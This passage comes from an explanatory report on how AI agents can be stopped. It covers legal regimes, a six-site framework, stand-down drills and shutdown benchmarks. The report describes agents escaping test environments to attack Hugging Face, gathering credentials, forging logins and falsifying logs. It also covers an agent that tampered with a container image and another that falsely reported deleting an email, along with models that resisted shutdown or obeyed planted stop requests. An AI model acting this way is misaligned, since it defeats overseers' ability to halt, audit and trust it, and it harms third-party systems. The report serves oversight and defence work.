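| Model output | Model provider | Provider, and the company for its own account | Provider, as far as its contract requires |
| Copying script | Company's engineers | Company's engineers | The engineer on duty |
| Unapproved second copy | Company's engineers | Company's engineers | Nobody, if their duties cover only Monday's plan |
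| Testing agent | Other firm | Other firm | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

The two gaps in the last column aren't technical, since somebody could stop either part within minutes.

### From an escalator to an AI agent

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice, for which a switch is only the equipment. Perez, a law professor, describes any such practice along four dimensions:

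- **Technical affordances:** what people can interrupt, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may order a stop, and against whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence justifies a stop.
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in that decision.

His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is visible, stopping the escalator is generally safe, and anyone present may press the button. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. Every rider was able and entitled to press the button, but none was responsible for doing so. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used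 the stop button within about two minutes.

Perez's second case is a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process contains. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and the controllers have to coordinate the stop with the other trains on the line.

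An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once, and it may also act to defeat the stop. The migration presents most of them even though the agent doesn't resist. The script needs time to finish its batch, just as a plant needs an orderly shutdown, and the testing agent runs on someone else's infrastructure.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites where people can halt a running agent. Different organisations usually control them, and something can survive a halt at each.

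| Site | Who usually controls it | What can survive a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program, which may try another tool or route |
| Server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program, if something starts it again elsewhere |
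| Servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program, with tool calls under way |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

The other firm has six sites of its own. If it shares no suppliers with the company, the migration involves twelve sites, and the company directly controls only two or three of them.

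Perez doesn't claim that his list of six is complete. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant only to read. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them, and he found no law that covers it.

Those with authority over a system can also order a partial shutdown that its operator has no technical means to carry out. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

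### A duty at every site

Perez would require whoever controls each site to keep the capacity to stop operations there and to use it when ordered. One organisation can have the authority to order a stop while another has the capacity to carry it out. For example, a regulator could order a cloud provider to use a control that the law already requires the provider to maintain.

He adds an emergency power over infrastructure, including computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could order any of them to interrupt specific activity to avert serious, imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons and limit disruption to other users, and the order would lapse after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

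Such an order would apply to several organisations, so Perez wants them to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. The plan would bind every party needed to carry out the stop. In effect, it would define a unit of control, the set of components that overseers must be able to stop or correct together. For the migration, the plan would name the model provider, the company's engineers and the other firm, and specify what each would halt.

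Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for control. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus vendors, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. According to one participant, the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

When more people can stop an agent, an attacker has more people to impersonate. Perez cites a case from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The component that checks who sent a stop order should therefore be separate from the agent, as should the program that carries out the order.

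### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding one: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The proportion depends partly on how he counts, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem and contain no stop requirement. If he counted them as one, the proportion would be seven out of 28.

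Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a running system. The measures in the other four apply to a service or its use. For instance, the California act requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output. The provider must do this within 96 hours of learning of the change, and everyone else's copy keeps running.

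Vietnam divides responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to another agency, a provider or a user, so the law does not specify which agency acts or who carries out the shutdown.

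None of the forty provides for a halt at several sites at once. Perez also found no law in force that covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply.

### Three legal texts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, has the most detailed definition of a shutdown. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A "full shutdown" would have ended the operation of three things:

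1. the training of a covered model, which initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train, or an expensively retrained version of one
2. a covered model that its developer controls
3. all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls.

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and modified copies, such as those given access to tools. A developer's own coding agent, including its model and harness, would probably have counted, but a script written by that agent would not, because it isn't a copy of the model. Oddly, on a literal reading, a copy that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, counted only if the extra training cost more than $10 million or the copy met another part of the definition.

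Under SB 1047, a full shutdown only had to include copies of a model "controlled by a developer," so it didn't have to include a copy running on a stranger's machine. The bill did list the escape of a model's weights (its learned parameters) as a safety incident, which the developer had to report within 72 hours.

A separate clause in SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models. Perez writes that "no measure covers the servers" in the American proposals, which is too strong for SB 1047, though he mentions the clause elsewhere. But the clause applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and the server in the migration would have been far too small to qualify.

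The EU's AI Act is less detailed. Under Article 14(4)(e), a human overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider has to build this in, and the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns the overseer. The clause doesn't list the system's parts. A court might decide that a system hasn't halted in a safe state while its script is still corrupting records, but it could also decide that the script is a separate program.

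The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep four abilities:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
2. end users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the technology down.

The bill's definition of an AI system includes any "software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using AI. That might cover the migration's nightly job, which sends mismatched records to a model, but not the copying script, which does not use a model once it is running. The bill's duties apply only to technology that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The customer in the migration would therefore have no duties, even if its model provider did.

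| | SB 1047 | EU Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Those the developer controls | The copy in the deployer's own system | Those the covered company runs |
| Derivatives | Most of those the developer controls | A firm that substantially modifies a system must build in its own stop | Probably, though the bill has no separate term for them |
| Tools | If combined with a copy the developer controls | If they count as part of the system | If they operate autonomously by using the AI |
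| Delegated agents | If they run on a copy the developer controls | No express rule | If they use the covered company's model |
| Unauthorised processes | If they run on a copy the developer controls | No express rule | If they use the covered company's model |

Of the four abilities in the House bill, the ability to suspend a "use pattern" is the most useful for dealing with unregistered agents, because a provider could block similar requests without first identifying their sender. The provider would still have to recognise the pattern, and processes that don't use its model would keep running.

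### Who may press the button

IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be able to shut down AI inside a company's other software. The EU gives this power to the customer's overseer and does not let any public authority use it. SB 1047 left the decision to the developer, who had to describe in advance when it would order a full shutdown.

The House bill adds a public authority, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Secretary would then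 have to verify this. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition of a covered incident may leave out the kind of event that worried Congress. In the 13 July text that one of the sponsors posted, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Red-teaming, as the bill defines it, requires a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in a structured test.

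Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. That description doesn't mention the model's tools or descendants.

Neither bill had become law by early October 2026. The House bill had gone to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked this without a vote on the bill itself. Paul feared that the rule was broad enough to cover ordinary software, such as programs that check doctors' prescriptions. Also on 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no time left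 to act on AI before the midterm elections.

### The testing agent at the other firm

If the testing agent used the same developer's model as the company's agent, a full shutdown under SB 1047 would have halted both, along with every other customer's agent that relied on the developer's servers. With the abilities in the House bill, the provider could suspend just the testing agent's account. But neither bill would let the company's engineer demand this, and the Secretary couldn't order it either, because some wrong dates of birth fall far short of a covered incident.

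The other firm might instead run a freely available model on its own servers. The model's original developer doesn't control that copy, so SB 1047's full shutdown wouldn't have included it. The House bill wouldn't cover the firm either, unless the firm earned at least $500 million a year from the model.

Article 14 would give the firm its own stop button if the agent counted as high-risk, which is unlikely for software that tests databases. Article 26(5) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The engineer could warn the firm about the swapped dates, but the firm would decide whether the warning was reason enough to suspend the agent.

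The company would do better with a contract, which Perez accepts as a source of stopping authority. It should state:

- who at the company may order a stop, and how the firm checks that the order is genuine
- how quickly the firm must halt the agent and confirm that it has stopped
- whether the order also covers any agents the firm has hired in turn.

The last term matters because the company has no contract with those agents' operators. The other firm would need to get the same promise from them, and they would need to get it from anyone they hire. If one contract were missing, the shutdown would not reach anything after it in the chain.

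Without a contract, the company can still protect its own systems. In IT Brew's article, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Disabling the testing agent's login would keep it out, although it could keep working with any records it has already copied.

### Processes that nobody controls

A duty to stop every part seems to fail for an unauthorised child process. Nobody approved it, so nobody accepted responsibility for it, and perhaps nobody knows it exists.

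Perez's remedy largely answers this by attaching the duty to places instead of programs. If the engineers must be able to stop everything on the company's server, they are responsible for the second copy of the script whether or not they know about it. Hugging Face's staff controlled their own machines, so they were able to stop the July intrusion there without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, and only OpenAI could stop them at their source.

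The duty is less useful if the process runs on a machine whose owner is careless, hostile or unaware of it. Perez discusses one remedy, a lease built into the processor that its manufacturer or a regulator would have to keep renewing. Letting the lease lapse would stop an unknown process, but it would also stop everything else on the chip. The proposals also concern specialised AI chips, and the copying script could run on an ordinary one.

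Better records would also help overseers find agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the US standards institute to develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidelines for tracking them and verifying who built them. These measures wouldn't give anyone the power or duty to stop an agent.

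### Gaps between duties

Dividing the work among several organisations can also mean that none of them stops the system. Perez gives an example from the EU act. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. The firm that trained the model and still runs it must cooperate, but the main duty now belongs to a company less able to stop the system.

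Most of the act's links between these organisations are duties to notify one another, and none requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A provider may have up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, while the migration script would finish in three days.

Even reliable organisations can leave gaps. Suppose five of them each control one part of a system, and each has a 95 per cent chance of stopping its part in time. If their failures are independent, the chance that every part stops is

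0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent

Overlapping duties improve this considerably. If two organisations can each stop every part, both fail on a given part only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance that all five parts stop is

0.9975⁵ ≈ 99 per cent

A single authority over everything would remove the division of control, but Perez doubts that it would remove the difficulty. The authority would still need a working connection to every site, a safe order for the halts and a way to check each one. For an ordinary job such as the migration, the company that started the work is better placed to coordinate, because it can keep the registry of what the agent started.

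The calculation for overlapping duties also assumes that the organisations act independently. On the escalator, many people could have pressed the button, but each may have expected someone else to do it. An interruption plan should therefore require each organisation to halt its part as soon as it receives a valid order, without waiting for the others, unless the plan sets a sequence for safety.

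## Can every part be found in time?

Definitions by descent and by authority depend on a search for the system's parts, because overseers can't stop a process they don't know about. Definitions by succession, influence and means of acting are said to need less searching.

The records of how people stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are detailed enough to test these claims.

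### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents made contact through a store of software packages that they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could cheat.

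Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software uses language models to pick out important security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intruders, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face cut off their network access on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates their last action to 14:14 UTC that day, four and a half days after the first. Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion only to "an autonomous AI agent system".

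OpenAI received an alert about its own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began ending test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July it connected the runs with the attack, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off and four days after the public disclosure. OpenAI's August technical report lists what its staff then had to stop.

| What had to stop | Who stopped it | When |
|---|---|---|
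| Agents' activity on Hugging Face's machines | Hugging Face | 13 July |
| Test runs in progress | OpenAI | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July |
| Six groups of containers and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and 311 package repositories they used for messages | OpenAI | First hours of 20 July |
| New runs of the same test | OpenAI | 20 July |
| All work using the main model's family | OpenAI | Reported complete by 23 July |
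| One more checkpoint from that family | OpenAI | 29 July |

The last checkpoint turned up almost ten days after the first runs ended. It had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook, and OpenAI doesn't report that it did any harm. The earlier formula for the length of a problem, D + O + L, doesn't include this search, so overseers who stop things from a list have to add the time it takes to find the last item. Here that took far longer than the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop.

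### Stopping agents without finding them

The cut-off at Hugging Face is good evidence for defining the system by its means of acting. The company ended the attack on its machines without identifying a single agent. It faced fewer agents by then. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it identified, and it doesn't know why. But the remaining agents kept attacking until they lost access.

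The cut-off protected only Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment were still taking control of the company's own systems.

Before the attack began, OpenAI had also tried withdrawing resources. On 5 July, after finding that agents had gained administrator access to the package store, it took the store offline and revoked their credentials. It then rebuilt the store and removed the login that research jobs had shared. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the public internet again.

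Over the next three days the agents acquired more credentials: access tokens for the rebuilt store that were valid for a year, and 14 working Hugging Face logins that they found in a public dataset. OpenAI could not have listed those logins on 5 July because its agents hadn't found them yet, and the logins belonged to other people anyway. Cutting off an agent's means of acting therefore requires a list of resources instead of a list of programs, and that list also goes out of date if the agent can acquire new ones. Hugging Face avoided this problem because it controlled the place where the agents were using the logins.

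The year-long tokens also show how large L can get. If nobody had found them, they could have worked until July 2027. OpenAI dealt with them indirectly on 20 July by blocking its research environment's access to the package store, regardless of which token a program held.

### Recruits and leftovers

Tracing which agents had started which others would have been a poor way to find the members of this group. One agent handed out about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. But OpenAI's test had started all of these agents, so an order to stop the coordinator and its descendants would have missed every agent it recruited.

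The order would have worked if overseers had started from the test, because it would then have covered all 1,200 agents, along with thousands that never used the message board. OpenAI did roughly this when it ended every active run and blocked new ones.

Even a complete list of runs would not have included what earlier runs had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a stored signing key, the material to decrypt it and a program for forging logins, which earlier agents had left in the package store. The new agents used them to become administrators again, although they weren't descended from the earlier agents and no old process had to survive. Some agents had also set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had handed in their tasks and stopped running.

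Agents also left behind a container image, the template from which a machine starts a container. They had put it in place of the stored copy of a trusted image. If OpenAI's test software had later started a container from it, the operating system would have recorded that software, rather than an agent, as the parent. OpenAI found no sign that this happened. A shutdown that traces an agent's descendants has to cover the files the agent wrote as well as the processes it started, at least where another program might run those files.

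Agents could also falsify the records that overseers would search. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied, an agent made its log show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. A registry that copied its entries from such logs would list the wrong program, so the entries should come from the machine that starts the process.

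METR published the count of 1,200 agents on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running an OpenAI model to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity of the 1,200 agents on the main message board. That is enough to show the size of the group, but responders in July could not have waited for the count.

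### Reaching agents through their own channels

Inheritance would have avoided some of this searching. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a script that fetched new instructions from a public dataset every five seconds. If overseers had been able to send a stop order through those instructions, one change to the dataset could have halted every copy of the script within seconds, without a list of machines. But the agents built the channel to control the attack, and the people who might have used it to stop them didn't know about it in time.

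The inheritance requirement also applies to agents that an agent creates, but these agents recruited others that already existed. This difference would matter less if OpenAI had trained all of them to accept shutdown. We can't tell from the incident whether they would have obeyed a shutdown instruction, because OpenAI ended their runs from outside.

A limit on each agent's influence might have missed the recruitment too. An agent that posted a working login greatly increased what hundreds of others could do without changing its own abilities. Armstrong found this gap in the penalty that Turner and colleagues tested. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

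### Finding a problem and deciding to stop it

The agents worked across at least four organisations' systems: OpenAI's, Hugging Face's, a cloud customer's server and an account at a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had kept at the storage company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and, in its own investigation, had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

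Each company could stop the agents on its own machines, but they found the connection only by comparing records. They needed a quick way to share evidence in addition to the duty Perez proposes at each site, and they needed a reason to use it before either knew the other was involved.

Better records would not have been enough at OpenAI, where staff had seen part of the problem in June. On 27 June an alert led them to agents from the same test, which were scanning the research network and using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI found these agents faster than it decided to stop the test, which it did three weeks later because of what the test's agents were doing to the company's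 systems.

### A package on fifteen machines

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and broke into a real organisation's systems. In one of them, the model wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry where Python programmers download code. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it, according to the BleepingComputer article in AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026).

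One of the systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Willison (2026) notes that the code sent credentials from that system back to Claude, and that the package was on PyPI for about an hour.

Anthropic could have ended the model's run at any point in that hour, but the package would have stayed on PyPI, where anyone could install it. Removing it from PyPI prevented new installations but left the copies people had already downloaded. Only the owners of the affected systems could delete those copies and change any stolen passwords. A full shutdown therefore required action by Anthropic, PyPI and up to 15 owners, most of whom probably did not know that an AI model was involved.

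This is a real example of the weakness in descent that the migration's shared date routine illustrated. Each machine would have recorded its owner's installation program as the parent, with nothing to link it to Claude. PyPI's scanners did better because they looked at what the code did, not who had started it.

Owners also can't act on a duty if they don't notice anything. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't detected the intrusions. The earliest incident was in April. According to Mexico Business News, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July.

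According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Finding them still took only about a day because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Most of the delay since April came before anyone looked. But transcripts can show overseers only what a model did during its run, and the package's later installations happened on other people's machines.

### Background processes that nobody ended

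Agents can also leave things running while carrying out ordinary requests. Shapira and colleagues gave each of six agents its own virtual machine and email account, and let it run commands freely. In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to get them into an endless loop.

In the first attempt, an agent had to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It stopped on its own after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check to a file and watch whether that file went out of date. The agent started two background scripts with no condition for ending and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent warned that the processes would be hard to kill later, but it left the existing two running.

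A third attempt, in which two agents compared notes, ended after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. Their exchange lasted at least nine days, and one agent scheduled a job to check indefinitely for the other's messages.

Two of the four attempts thus left something running, but they don't establish a failure rate, because the researcher was trying to cause loops and both agents used the same model (Kimi K2.5). Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough to show that. The result also fits their finding that agents rarely scheduled work on their own initiative, since here somebody had asked for monitoring and the agents chose a permanent way to provide it.

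These leftovers would be easy to miss. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or fewer than 7,000 a day. Many individual transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. An alarm set to catch heavy use would have missed the conversation, and the two scripts might not have used the model at all after they started.

If the agent ran in a control group, that group would have contained both scripts. Cutting off model output would have ended the conversation but left the scripts running. Inheritance would not have helped, because the agent had written no stop condition into the scripts.

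### What 1,213 incidents can show

Perez looked more broadly at how often anyone stops a harmful system. He gathered about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI and had two language models from different laboratories classify each one independently, following rules he had fixed beforehand. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for the analysis.

The models also classified what was missing when a stop had been possible but didn't happen. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly the technical capacity. This is a reason not to rely on authority alone for agents, because people with a duty to stop an agent also need the technical means to do it.

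The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. The collection consists of incidents in which harm occurred, so it would leave out a system that someone halted before it did any. It also covers many kinds of harm besides those that agents cause. For example, switching off a model would achieve little once a false image has spread.

Fixing the rules in advance prevented Perez from adjusting the categories to suit his theory, and using two laboratories' models reduces the risk that one model's tendencies shaped the result. But both models could make the same mistake, particularly about whether a stop would have been possible, because public accounts of an incident often leave out what controls the operator had. "Technical capacity" is also a broad category that could cover both an operator who can't find a process and one who has found it but can't end it, so the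 data don't show how much of the problem is finding the process.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test whether it finds every part by ordering a group of agents to stop and checking what is still acting. An article in Homeland Security News Wire calls this a stand-down drill. The organisation checks that the agents have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that buyers should require the test before they give agents any access, and that it must cover agents working as a team. It reports no results from such a drill.

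For the results to say anything about hidden parts, the people running the drill need to know some of the answers beforehand. They could proceed as follows:

1. Let the agents work on a realistic job for long enough to start scripts, schedule tasks and save notes.
2. Secretly plant some extra parts, such as a background script in its own session, a nightly job and a copied access key.
3. Order a stop, and have the usual staff carry it out with their usual tools.
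4. Watch from outside for network traffic, database changes and uses of the agents' credentials.
5. Record when the last action happened and which planted parts the staff missed.

Watching from outside matters because agents' own reports can be wrong. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied claimed to have deleted a secret email that its owner could still see in the mailbox. The watch also has to last longer than the longest wait before a scheduled job runs. In the database migration, a one-hour drill on Tuesday afternoon would have missed the job due at two o'clock that night.

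Finding every planted part proves less when fewer parts are planted. If staff find all 60, their method might still miss one part in 20, because such a method would find all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. With only ten planted parts, it would find them all about 60 per cent of the time.

Staff can also estimate how many unplanted parts they have missed by comparing two lists made in different ways. Suppose the registry lists 40 processes, a sweep of the machines finds 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The sweep found 32 of the registry's 40, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all processes, then

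total ≈ 50 / 0.8 ≈ 62

The two lists together contain 58 different processes, so about four are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a process more likely to be on the other. But a process missing from the registry may well be hard for a sweep to find too, in which case the number missing from both is higher.

To compare the five answers, an organisation could repeat the drill with a different method each time. It might first stop only what the registry lists, then only withdraw resources, and then only send a stop order to the agents. It could also limit the agents' influence beforehand and measure what they do after the order. To test authority, it would involve an outside firm and time how long that firm took to halt its part. The time of the last action would show how much each method depends on a search. OpenAI's 35-second figure for its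 later Control Room does not include that search.

OpenAI says it is building tools to halt tests by the type of work, agent or task, which would let staff stop a whole group without listing its members. A drill could measure whether such a stop reaches leftovers as well as running agents. The drill would still be least useful for hiding places that nobody had thought of. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store, the agents passed messages in the names of folders, and few people designing a drill in June would have planted a leftover there.

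## Can a stop rely on the system's cooperation?

People designing a drill might never think of a hiding place such as a folder name, but the agents that used it could have pointed it out. Asking an agent what it had left running would save overseers a lot of time if they could believe the answer. But if their only way of stopping the agent depended on that answer, a wrong answer could leave it running.

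### Willingness and force

Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". If designers penalise deception, an agent can still gain by finding a gap in the penalty, as with Hudson's penalty on unstoppable helpers. Soares and colleagues argue that letting the agent search for a gap is already a mistake, even if the designers expect it to find nothing, because they have built a program that will harm them if it succeeds. A very capable agent might also get around limits that looked solid. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of fixing the heating.

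The opposing view is that a stop which needs the agent's consent is no safeguard. People order a stop because something has gone wrong, and whatever went wrong may also have made the agent unwilling to stop. For example, an attacker who takes over an agent by planting instructions in a file can add an instruction to ignore stop requests. Suppose an agent goes wrong in one job in 100 and ignores stop requests in one job in 100. The two faults would coincide in one job in 10,000 if they were unrelated, but in one job in 100 if they always had the same cause.

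Designers can accept both arguments, because one concerns what to build and the other concerns what to rely on. A company can train its agent to accept a stop and still kill the agent's control group from outside. The outside stop is also more likely to work if the agent isn't trying to evade it.

People still disagree somewhat about whether to run an agent that may not be willing to cooperate with a shutdown. Soares and colleagues write that failing to make an agent corrigible seems reason enough to give up on a project. Someone who trusts outside controls more might run the agent anyway.

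### What only the agent may know

The two arguments also support different actions in the first few minutes after a stop order. In the database migration, the employee who lent the agent her login may have told nobody else. The registry doesn't list the login, but the agent's working text may show where it came from. If the engineer cuts off model output immediately, nobody can ask the agent about the login. If the engineer waits for an answer, a cooperative agent can report the login, but an uncooperative one has a few more minutes to use it.

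According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell its programmers about them. Such an agent might report, without being asked, that an unapproved second copy of the script was running.

The engineer can reduce the risk of asking the agent questions by first disconnecting its tools and blocking new programs from starting. The agent can then write an answer but can't act on anything directly. Programs it has already started keep running while it answers, so the engineer should stop the known ones before asking and keep the questions short.

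The agent's answer can add to the engineer's search, but it can't show that the search is finished. If the agent names a scheduled job that nobody knew about, the engineer can look for it, and finding it helps whatever the agent's motives were. The engineer can't do the same with a claim that nothing else is running. If the registry lists ten helpers and the agent names only seven, its list is clearly incomplete. But if it names all ten, it may have left out an eleventh because it expected nobody to know about it.

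If the agent is unwilling, the engineer also can't trust any record it could have altered, as the falsified logs from the Hugging Face incident illustrate. The engineer would have to rebuild the list of descendants from records the agent couldn't change, which takes longer and may miss the borrowed login.

### How often models accept a stop

Early results were discouraging. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested 13 models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

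Newer models resist much less often in a different test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turned recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests, in three steps:

1. Cut off a recording at a randomly chosen point.
2. Insert a request to stop, such as a message that the job has been cancelled.
3. Show the result to a model and record how it responds.

The model could stop, postpone stopping or refuse. Before choosing, it could have the test software check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature.

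Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using 50 jobs from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software; 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs; and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents.

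Another, smaller set of tests omitted the signature check. In some of these, the model came across a stop request planted in a file or database result. A model should ignore such a request, because anyone could have put it there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without check | Obeyed planted request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
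| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for a stranger if it can't check who sent the request. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones. A stop imposed from outside the model avoids this trade-off because the model doesn't have to judge who sent the order.

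The signature check may not be the only reason for the lower rates in the first column. In the same tests, the model was also told which operator to trust and how to stop, and was reminded that it could check the request.

On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the software had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some replies gave finishing or submitting the work as a reason for delay. This can be a good reason, since the migration script should finish its batch before it halts. Of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues could classify, 18.5 per cent were replies that agreed to stop and gave no reason for delay, but chose the option to postpone. The failure rates therefore somewhat overstate how often models resist.

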